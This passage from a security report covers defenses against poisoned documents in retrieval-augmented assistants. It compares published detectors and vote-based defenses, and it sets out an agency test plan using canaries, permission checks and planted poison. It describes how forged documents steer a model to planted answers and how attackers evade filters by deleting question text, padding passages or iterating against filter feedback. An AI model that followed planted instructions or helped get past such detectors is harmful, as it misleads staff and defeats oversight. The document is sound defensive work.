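Another approach detects poison from the reranker's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes a relevance score. The activations hold more information than the score, which lets well-written forgeries through. Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on these activations in *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*. Their system, CEG-RAG, uses multi-instance learning, which trains on whole groups of examples, to judge whether a set of retrieved chunks contains poison and which chunks are responsible. It replaces those chunks before the model answers, so the number of chunks in the prompt stays the same.

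CEG-RAG detected more than 85% of the poisoned sets and located more than 88.4% of the suspicious chunks. It cut the attack success rate by an average of 88.7% on three question sets, and Moradi and colleagues describe its false positive rate as very low. It doesn't depend on poisoned chunks resembling each other, so in principle it could catch a single poisoned memo. But a trained classifier learns from the poison in its training data, so good results on one attack don't show that it would recognise another.

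### During generation: reliance on one chunk

A poisoned chunk has to change the answer to do any harm, so a system can look for chunks with an unusually large effect. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, have the model answer once with all the retrieved chunks and then once more with each chunk left out. For chunk *i* the score is

*A*ᵢ = (1 − *s*ᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, *H* − *H*₋ᵢ),

where *s*ᵢ is the similarity between the two answers, *H* is the model's uncertainty with all the chunks and *H*₋ᵢ is its uncertainty without chunk *i*. If leaving out the forged memo changes "eight weeks" to "twelve weeks", with a similarity of 0.7, and lowers the uncertainty by 0.2, the memo scores 0.4. A chunk about parking changes nothing and scores about zero. The system discards the chunk with the highest score before the final answer.

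In the main test, this cut the attack success rate from 10.1% to zero. The test was small, with between 33 and 190 questions open to attack in each condition, and each condition was run only once. Zero successes in 190 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6%, and zero in 33 with up to about 9%. Kumar and colleagues created the poisoned passages by having a language model alter genuine ones, and they have not yet tested the method on PoisonedRAG. The method also needs a lot of computation, since five chunks require six answers from the model.

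If two forged memos both say eight weeks, leaving out either one doesn't change the answer, so neither gets a high score. A harmless chunk can also score highly when it is the only one with the answer. Without the leave policy, the answer might change to "I don't know," which is a large change. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and the second is serious for an agency that keeps each rule in one place.

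*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method for detecting the opposite pattern, in which several chunks push the model towards the same words. TRACE calculates how strongly each token in the retrieved text affects the probability that the model will begin with "Yes, the answer is:". It flags possible poisoning if the same influential words recur across chunks. This requires access to the model's internal calculations, so it won't work with most commercial services.

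At a balanced setting, TRACE caught about 88% of poisoned sets and wrongly flagged 13% of harmless ones. The false positive rate rose to 39% when at least three honest passages supported the same correct answer, though that figure comes from only 17 questions. TRACE also often identifies the attacker's chosen answer, which helps an investigator search the store for more copies. It isn't designed to catch a single poisoned document. Leaving out one chunk at a time works best in that case. An agency could run both methods, but it would then get false alarms from both.

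### Answering on each chunk and taking a vote

A system can limit the influence of poison without identifying it. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) have the model answer separately from each chunk or small group of chunks, and then combine the answers. If an attacker plants a forged memo declaring every earlier policy void, the model still answers from the other chunks or groups without that memo in its input, so the memo can influence only one of the answers being combined.

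Suppose the right answer has *a* votes and its strongest rival has *b*. An attacker who replaces *r* chunks does the most damage by replacing ones that voted for the right answer with ones that vote for the rival. The count becomes *a* − *r* against *b* + *r*, so the right answer still wins if

*a* − *r* > *b* + *r*, or *a* − *b* > 2*r*.

If the right answer leads by 8 votes to 1, each replaced document can cut that lead of 7 by at most 2. The right answer therefore survives three replacements, which leave it ahead by at least 5 votes to 4, but a fourth can make it lose 4 to 5. These limits hold whatever the poison says and however much the attacker knows about the system.

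Xiang and colleagues use a less cautious version for attackers who can add documents but not alter existing ones. New chunks can push out only the lowest-ranked old ones, so to guarantee an answer against *r* additions, the system sets aside the bottom *r* chunks, counts the votes of the rest, and requires a lead of more than *r*. If five chunks give the right answer and the five ranked below them give no answer, the right answer is guaranteed against four additions. The general rule would guarantee it against only two replacements.

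Written answers are harder to count than votes, since "twelve weeks" and "the limit is 12 weeks" mean the same thing. Xiang and colleagues extract keywords from each answer, count each keyword once per answer and keep the frequent ones. The model then writes a final answer from those keywords without seeing the chunks. On a set of questions about recent news, without an attack, this system answered 71% correctly and ordinary RAG answered 69%. It could guarantee a correct answer for 38% of the questions. The experiments focused on one malicious chunk among ten.

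The guarantee fails when only one document contains the answer. If the leave policy produces one vote for twelve weeks and the other nine chunks contain nothing relevant, the lead is 1, but guaranteeing the answer against even a single replaced chunk requires a lead of more than 2. One forged memo can tie the vote, or win it by pushing the policy out of the top ten. A better way of counting votes wouldn't help because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone unless the useful ones outnumbered the malicious ones. Answering from each group of chunks separately also causes errors when the twelve-week rule is in one chunk and its exceptions are in another, because the model never reads the two together unless they fall in the same group.

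The guarantee also holds only if the number of poisoned chunks retrieved stays below a limit, which voting can't enforce. In PoisonedRAG's original tests, nearly all the retrieved chunks were poisoned. Jiao and colleagues tested the voting system on HotpotQA with ten retrieved chunks and Llama 2 13B. Voting cut the attack success rate from 74% to 33% when three chunks were poisoned, but only from 77% to 62% when five were. With GPT-4o, voting made almost no difference in either case.

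Later work also often assumes that few chunks are poisoned. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which combines the embeddings of several small samples of the retrieved text, poisons 20% of the chunks by default, rounded down, which means one chunk when there are eight. An agency can help enforce such a limit by giving each source one vote, however many chunks it supplies. Otherwise, a long memo that intake software splits into five chunks could get five votes.

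### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Suppose an employee complains that the assistant told her the limit was eight weeks. If the system kept the exact prompt, the agency can look for the passage responsible. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) replays that prompt with parts of it hidden. It first hides text that matches the bad answer. If the answer persists, it hides whole chunks one at a time to find the one whose absence weakens the answer most. It then does the same with sentences and phrases inside that chunk, and finally halves the phrase repeatedly to find the shortest piece of text that affects the answer.

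The search tests at most five chunks, five sentences and twelve phrases in each round, so the amount of testing doesn't grow with the size of the store. It also works with commercial models because it needs only their answers.

Cui and Liu used an F-score, where 1 is a perfect match, to measure how closely the marked text matched the planted text. Across five attacks, the averages for six models ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on one question set and from 0.69 to 0.96 on another. Older tracers, such as RAGForensics, mark whole chunks. RAGForensics uses a language model to classify each retrieved document, removes those classified as poisoned, and searches again until it finds no more. Cui and Liu adapted it to mark short passages, and it scored 0.36 to 0.72 on the easier question set. Precise marking lets an administrator remove one false sentence from a long document and keep the rest.

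Tracing finds the text that caused an answer but doesn't show whether that text is false. If an employee reports a correct answer as wrong, tracing will lead to the genuine policy. Cui and Liu assume that people report errors honestly, and an investigator would still have to compare the passage with a trusted source. The method also can't help with false answers that nobody notices. Storing the prompts creates another copy of any personal data in them.

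### False alarms when poison is rare

If ten documents in a store of a million are poisoned, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will flag about 10,000 harmless documents. Even if it catches all ten poisoned ones, only about one flagged document in 1,000 will be poisoned. A reviewer spending five minutes on each flagged document would need more than 800 hours to check them all.

In general, if π is the share of documents that are poisoned, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned is

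π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned in this store, a detector that catches all ten would need a false positive rate of about 0.001%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector is that accurate, a tester would have to run it on about 300,000 harmless documents without one false alarm. Kumar and Sahaym's comparison used 400 retrieved chunks in each condition, which is a normal size for this research. They also found that 12 of 21 published evaluations gave no false positive rate for the setting that the defense actually uses.

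Knowing where documents came from makes the problem much easier. If all ten poisoned documents are among 5,000 unsigned ones, and the agency runs the detector only on those 5,000, it gets about 50 false alarms instead of 10,000. One in six flagged documents is then poisoned, and a person could review all the flagged documents in a day. Signatures are useful even though they can't prove that a document is true.

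A filter that runs after retrieval examines far fewer documents, but it runs on every question. If it wrongly removes 1% of harmless chunks and each question retrieves ten, about 9.6% of questions lose at least one, assuming the errors are independent. This may not matter unless the lost chunk was the only one with the answer. If ten of 10,000 questions retrieved poison, TRACE at its balanced setting would catch about nine of them and raise about 1,300 false alarms. Chen and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend using TRACE to select cases for further checks, not to block answers automatically.

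### Fixed attacks and attackers who know the defense

PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question at the start of every poisoned passage. A filter can score well just by reacting to this, although an attacker can easily leave the question out. Kumar and Sahaym deleted it from the passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of them. These are the shares of poisoned chunks that several filters missed, with the shares of harmless chunks they removed in brackets:

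| Filter | Question included | Question deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only for the question's exact words | 0% (2.5%) | 88.2% (2.3%) |
| Perplexity | 100% (0.5%) | 100% (0.5%) |
| Wording and similarity to the question (Cheng and colleagues) | 19.1% (6.5%) | 76.3% (6.1%) |
| Contradictions between chunks | 93.5% (45.8%) | 86.6% (38.8%) |
| RAGDefender, which groups similar chunks | 4.5% (2.5%) | 17.2% (11.7%) |
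| TrustRAG's first stage, which also groups them | 0% (14.9%) | 7.0% (15.3%) |

When poisoned passages contained the question's exact words, a simple search for those words detected the passages better than most published defenses did. Once the question was removed, the two methods that compare chunks with each other worked best, because the poisoned passages still resembled one another. However, TrustRAG, which groups similar chunks, removed 66.5% of the harmless chunks when tested on financial documents.

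Length can also reveal poisoned passages. In the medical collection, they were so much shorter than the harmless ones that word count separated the two perfectly. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the poisoned passages to a normal length with meaningless filler, TrustRAG's miss rate rose from zero to 82.7%. The miss rate of a classifier they had trained themselves rose from zero to 98.6%, yet its AUC was still 0.953. The classifier still ranked most of the poison above most of the harmless text, but nearly all of the poison now fell below the threshold for removal, so an agency that checked only the AUC wouldn't notice that the filter had stopped working. With a new threshold that wrongly removed 5% of harmless chunks, the classifier missed 32.1% of the poisoned ones.

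Neither change required the attacker to know anything about the defense. An attacker who does know it can test each document against the filter and keep revising until it passes. Three defenses published in 2026 have results for both kinds of attack:

| Defense | Fixed attack | Attacker who knows the defense |
|---|---|---|
| RAGShield | 0% success | 0% with new documents, 17.5% with edits to existing ones |
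| GuardRAG, with Llama 2 13B on HotpotQA | 6% success | 6% when the poison forms two groups, 23% when the attacker can use the filter's feedback |
| Kumar and Sahaym's classifier | Missed 1.5% of poisoned chunks | Missed 97.7% |

For the 23% result, the attacker wrote 15 passages for each question and used the filter's feedback to choose five that were less alike. Accuracy was 64% under this attack and 88% when the attacker only split the poison into two groups. GuardRAG still helped, since the same attack succeeded for 77% of questions without it. The attacker in Kumar and Sahaym's test could make up to 500 attempts per document and learned only whether each version passed. Kumar and Sahaym offer their classifier as a warning and don't recommend it as a defense.

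A fourth test produced a more favorable result, but it is hard to interpret because the attacks may have been weak. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests three defense-aware attacks against a layered defense for building rules, and none did better than the ordinary attack. But none did better with the defense switched off either, and one could produce no poison for 40 of its 72 targets. A follow-up kept only the last layer active, and only one of the three attacks was built to evade that layer.

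The evidence for other recent defenses is thinner. Kumar and colleagues consider coordinated poison the most plausible way around leaving out one chunk at a time, but they have not measured how well the method works against it. Chen and colleagues say they have not validated TRACE against attacks that don't repeat answer words. The published summary of CEG-RAG's results doesn't mention any test against an attacker who knows the defense.

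*Protection Is Not One Event* covers 47 pieces of research on poisoning, injected instructions and document origin, and judges that about half of them did enough testing against adaptive attackers. It cites a case in which an attacker with full access to the retriever raised a document detector's miss rate to about 96%. *Semantic Chameleon* reports that in a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defenses, combined defenses did better than single ones but still let some attacks through.

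## What should be tested before a system goes live?

Poison detectors let some forged memos through, and a permission filter enforces the permissions in the index even if they are wrong. The agency should therefore check its files and their permissions before it tests anything. The order of the tests also matters, because an early result can change what later tests need to cover, and the canary test has to begin before training.

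The table gives a test plan for the staff assistant. The thresholds are examples and don't come from any official standard. The agency can choose different ones, but it should write them down before it sees the results, because people can easily find reasons to accept a 4% failure rate once a test has produced one.

| Step | Decision | Example threshold (illustration only) | Response to a failure |
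|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record each file's source, owner and readers | Which files the agency will consider | Every file has an owner, and a check of 300 random files finds none with the wrong readers | Keep the folder out until its owner corrects it |
| 2. Choose what to leave out | What goes into the store and the fine-tuning data | At least one user in 20 needs each type of record | Remove the data and every copy of it |
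| 3. Plant canaries, then fine-tune | Who may use the model | With 300 planted canaries, the model writes out no codes and median exposure is below 1.2 | Restrict access, retrain or give up fine-tuning |
| 4. Test permissions | Whether staff may search the store | No forbidden chunk reaches a prompt, and permitted accounts find 95% of the planted facts | Stop, repair the fault and check similar folders |
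| 5. Poison an isolated copy of the store | Whether outsiders' documents may share the store | The assistant gives the planted answer to at most 2 of 100 targeted questions, and no private text leaves the system | Move outside documents to a separate store, or restrict the subjects covered |
| 6. Review | Release, release to fewer people, or stop | No failure remains open | Return to the step that failed |
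| 7. Release to a small group and monitor | Whether to admit everyone | Two weeks with 50 users and no forbidden chunk in the logs | Switch the assistant off and investigate |

### Sources, owners and permissions

For each file, the agency records where it came from, who is responsible for its contents, who may read it and whether it belongs to a restricted category such as personnel records. The responsible person is needed because software can detect that the whole agency has access to a folder, but only someone who knows the material can judge whether it should.

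If a check of 300 random files finds no errors, the error rate could still be about 1%, or 2,000 files in a store of 200,000. The check shows that the records are in reasonable order, but the agency still has to test permissions later.

The agency should also store a hash of each file to detect later edits. If it can't yet sign every document, Patil proposes working up to it in four levels: confirm the web address a document came from, store its hash at intake, compare it with several official sources, and finally require a full signature. The maximum trust score for a document rises with each level, from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Patil has designed the lower levels but not built them. The computing takes only about ten minutes for 100,000 documents, so most of the work is tracking down document owners.

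Patil's content checks stopped every attack when 2% of the test store was already poisoned, but when 5% was poisoned, 5.7% of attacks succeeded. Before turning on checks like these, someone at the agency should read the current policies on leave, pay and conduct to look for text that has already been poisoned.

### What to leave out

The staff assistant needs the policies on leave, travel and conduct, but it rarely needs disciplinary notices or colleagues' medical letters. Personnel officers do need those records, so the agency can give them a separate assistant with its own document store. An employee who asks the staff assistant about parental leave then can't get Ms Okafor's letter, even if the permission filter fails.

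The case for leaving records out of fine-tuning is even stronger. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends that organisations generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. On a strict reading, if a model were fine-tuned on personnel letters, all its output would count as personnel records, even an answer about train fares. The agency deploying the system could instead teach the model its house style from policies and blank templates. Private facts that staff need for their work belong in the retrieval store.

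The NSA and its partners also advise organisations not to store suspicious data. An agency may have to keep a suspicious job application as a record, but can keep it somewhere the retriever doesn't search.

### What has to happen before training

If the agency remembers the canary test only after fine-tuning, it has missed its chance. A canary that was absent from training is a control canary, and a model's response to it tells the agency nothing about memorization. Several other preparations are just as hard to make up for later:

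- **A random sample of real letters that stays out of training.** Without it, the agency can't measure the false positive rate of a membership test.
- **A copy of the original model.** Leakage figures need this baseline, and a supplier may withdraw an old model.
- **Random marks in files that go to a contractor.** The agency has to add them before it hands the files over.
- **The exact list of training files.** Without it, nobody can later say whose records the model learned from.

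Permission and poison tests on the store can wait, because they don't involve training.

An agency that has already fine-tuned without canaries can repeat the run with them. If it keeps the old model in service, the second run tests only the training procedure. If it can't repeat the run, it should assume that the model can reveal anything in its training data and limit access to people who may read all of that data.

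The exposure threshold is 1.2 because, if a model has memorized nothing and the canaries don't influence each other, the median exposure of 300 canaries will be above 1.2 only about once in 80 tests. If the model passes on both counts, the agency could let all staff use it. If exposure is too high but the model writes out no code, the agency could limit use to people with access to the training letters. If the model writes out a code, the agency could retrain from the original model with fewer training passes, fewer records or differential privacy. Training the leaky model further is a poor substitute, because the *Sleeping Secrets* experiments recovered addresses that later training had made harder to elicit.

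### Permissions first, then poison

The example threshold for forbidden chunks is zero because even one in a prompt means something is broken. The agency should fix permissions before it tests for poisoning, since the fix changes which documents are candidates for the prompt.

Requiring that no poisoning attack succeed would be unrealistic, because no model resists every false document. If two attacks in 100 succeed, the true success rate could still be about 6%, so the agency shouldn't assume it is 2%. The agency should also count the correct answers that the system stops giving once the poison is added, and any private text that the system sends out because of a planted instruction.

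The test documents should enter the isolated copy by the same routes as real ones, such as the job-application form, so that the test also covers the intake checks. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the volunteer software-security project OWASP, also warns of CVs with hidden instructions. The agency can submit a test CV whose hidden instruction only adds an odd word to the answer.

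If the assistant fails, the agency can take outsiders' documents out of the main store, or have the assistant use only signed policies to answer questions about pay and leave. Patil's design similarly requires a minimum trust score of 0.8 for legal and medical questions, 0.6 for financial ones and 0.3 for routine procedures.

Someone who didn't build the assistant should do the review at step 6, and they should see the failed prompts as well as the totals. Owners of the most sensitive folders should be able to withdraw their files at this point. After release, the agency can keep one invented letter in a folder that only a test account may open, and set an alarm to go off if the letter reaches another user's prompt.

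### What a buyer can still test

If the agency buys a finished model instead of training one, it can't add canaries to the training data. It can still run every permission and poison test if it connects the model to its own store and the supplier lets it see the retrieved chunks. The contract should therefore include access to retrieval logs. If the supplier will fine-tune the model on the agency's data, the agency can plant canaries in that data before sending it.

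The agency can also create two customer accounts, load an invented fact through one and ask about it through the other. This tests whether the supplier keeps its customers' data separate. Other promises are harder to check from outside. FINOS advises firms to get a written commitment that the supplier won't train on their inputs or outputs, make sure it keeps no logs or session data by default, and ask about any caching that reuses earlier computation.

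The buyer may want to know whether the supplier trained on particular records. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defenses from the US standards agency NIST (2025), lists two public software libraries for testing this through membership inference, TensorFlow Privacy and ML Privacy Meter. A buyer can use such tools to look for signs of leakage, but rarely has the held-back records needed to prove that the supplier used a particular record.

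Hidden triggers are the hardest problem for a buyer. NIST describes ways to inspect a model for poisoning before deployment, but most of the defenses it covers were designed for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern. One involves training thousands of models for comparison. NIST calls the design of models that resist poisoning by suppliers a critical open problem. Limiting which files the model can reach and what it can send protects the buyer better than inspecting the model.

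The NSA and its partners recommend that buyers strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that a model is free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens the certificate considerably, because a supplier that never checked its data could honestly sign it. The buying agency should also ask which tests the supplier ran, on which version of the model, with how many canaries and at what false positive rate.

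### Changes that call for a retest

The NSA and its partners say that verification and validation are necessary each time new data or user feedback enters a model. Repeating the whole test plan for every new file would be impractical in a busy office, so the agency deploying the system should choose tests that suit each change.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New documents from an existing source | A forged file, or one with the wrong readers | Intake checks on every file, and a short automatic permission test each night |
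| A new source, such as a shared mailbox | Permissions that don't copy across, or a new way in for outsiders | The full permission test, and the poison test by the new route |
| A new language model | It obeys requests or planted instructions that the old one ignored | Extraction and poison tests, and the canary test if the agency fine-tunes it |
| Further fine-tuning | Records that had faded become easier to recover | Questions about the old canaries, plus new canaries in the new data |
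| A new embedding model | Different chunks rank first, old similarity thresholds no longer fit, and the rebuilt index may lose its permissions | Every test on the store |
| Changed permissions | Former readers keep access through the index or saved answers | Permission tests for the affected groups, at once and after the next synchronisation |

A supplier may update a hosted model without much notice. The agency can ask the supplier to announce new versions, and run a short set of tests each week in case it doesn't.

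Some attackers poison a system after its release. NIST cites Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users poisoned within 24 hours in 2016, along with attacks on Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service. In all three cases, the attackers relied on the system continuing to learn from new material. A staff assistant that saves its answers or indexes incoming mail can be poisoned in the same way.

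The agency should raise an alarm whenever the answer to an important question changes, and have someone check whether the policy changed too. The NSA and its partners suggest using the speed of a decline in performance to tell an attack from ordinary change. A slow decline more likely means that the data has drifted, while a sudden, dramatic one suggests an attacker. This rule would miss the forged leave memo. If the memo makes the system get one of 500 monitored questions wrong, accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

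### Legal duties and official advice

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, would apply to an agency in a member state. Article 32 requires security measures that suit the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing them. It doesn't prescribe any particular test for a language model.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) promotes consistent application of that law. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting the data of people in the training set directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both "insignificant". The assessment must allow for all the means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. National authorities judge this case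 by case from the organisation's documents.

A low canary score can support a claim that the model is anonymous, but it can't prove it. A test that used only simple prompts would be weak evidence, since someone with stronger methods might be reasonably likely to attack the model. A failed test means that the GDPR still applies to the model and the agency needs a lawful basis for using it, not that the model is illegal. The retrieval store contains personal data whatever the test result, because it holds the full letters.

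The EDPB also says that when an organisation deploys somebody else's model and the model retains personal data, authorities should consider whether the organisation made an appropriate assessment of whether the developer had processed that data unlawfully. The assessment should cover where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement, and it should be more detailed when the risk is higher. The organisation does this mainly by asking for records, and a membership test can't replace it.

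The NSA guidance on AI data is advice. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says that federal agencies and other organisations are "encouraged" to review it. NIST's taxonomy describes attacks and defences but doesn't set rules. OWASP's lists have no legal force either, although a contract could require a supplier to follow them. American agencies have separate duties to safeguard controlled unclassified information.

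Much of this advice describes risks but includes no tests for them. The NSA and its partners warn that attackers can extract sensitive information from training data, but they don't describe a canary test or set an acceptable level of leakage. OWASP warns of leaks between groups of users, recovery of text from embeddings, and poisoned documents. It recommends access controls built into the store, source checks, and logs that nobody can alter, but gives no procedure for testing whether these controls work. An agency could adopt all of them and still have the permission fault that exposed Ms Okafor's letter.

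OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for its latest list of the ten main risks to language-model applications. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, disclosure of sensitive information ranks second, data and model poisoning fifth, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings ninth. The ranking covers all kinds of applications, including many without a document store, so the ninth-place ranking doesn't justify testing a RAG system's document store last. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, advises organisations to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to enforce limits on what it can access and do.

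### Risks that the tests create

Canaries planted in the final model stay there, so an employee might get an answer about someone who doesn't exist. The agency should keep the rules in its canary letters correct and invent only the names and codes. It should also keep the full list of canaries so an output filter can block them and record the attempt.

A poisoned document planted in an isolated test copy could reach the live system through a backup or automatic synchronisation. Testers should cut the copy's connections to the live system, give every planted document a unique marker and search the live store for the markers afterward. Each planted document should also give a false answer to a real but low-stakes question, such as which floor the travel office is on, so that it would do little harm if it reached the live system. A document about an invented subject would also be harmless, but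 no genuine document would compete with it, so the test would overstate the attack's success.

The copy contains the same personal data as the original, and the logs of a successful extraction test contain the extracted letters. Both need the same protection as the personnel files. The agency should encrypt the copy from the start and destroy the key after the test, since deleting the copy may not be enough. It should also close the test accounts, especially any that can read everything.

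Passing a test can also give the agency too much confidence, particularly if the builders kept adjusting the assistant until it passed. Suppose the assistant gives the attacker's answer to 6% of targeted questions. It still has about a 6% chance of meeting the limit of 2 in 100 by luck. If the builders make ten changes that don't help and test each version on 100 fresh questions, the chance that at least one version passes is about 44%. If they reuse the same questions instead, they may fix the assistant's answers to those questions and nothing else. The reviewer should therefore keep a final set of questions that the builders never see, and use it only once.
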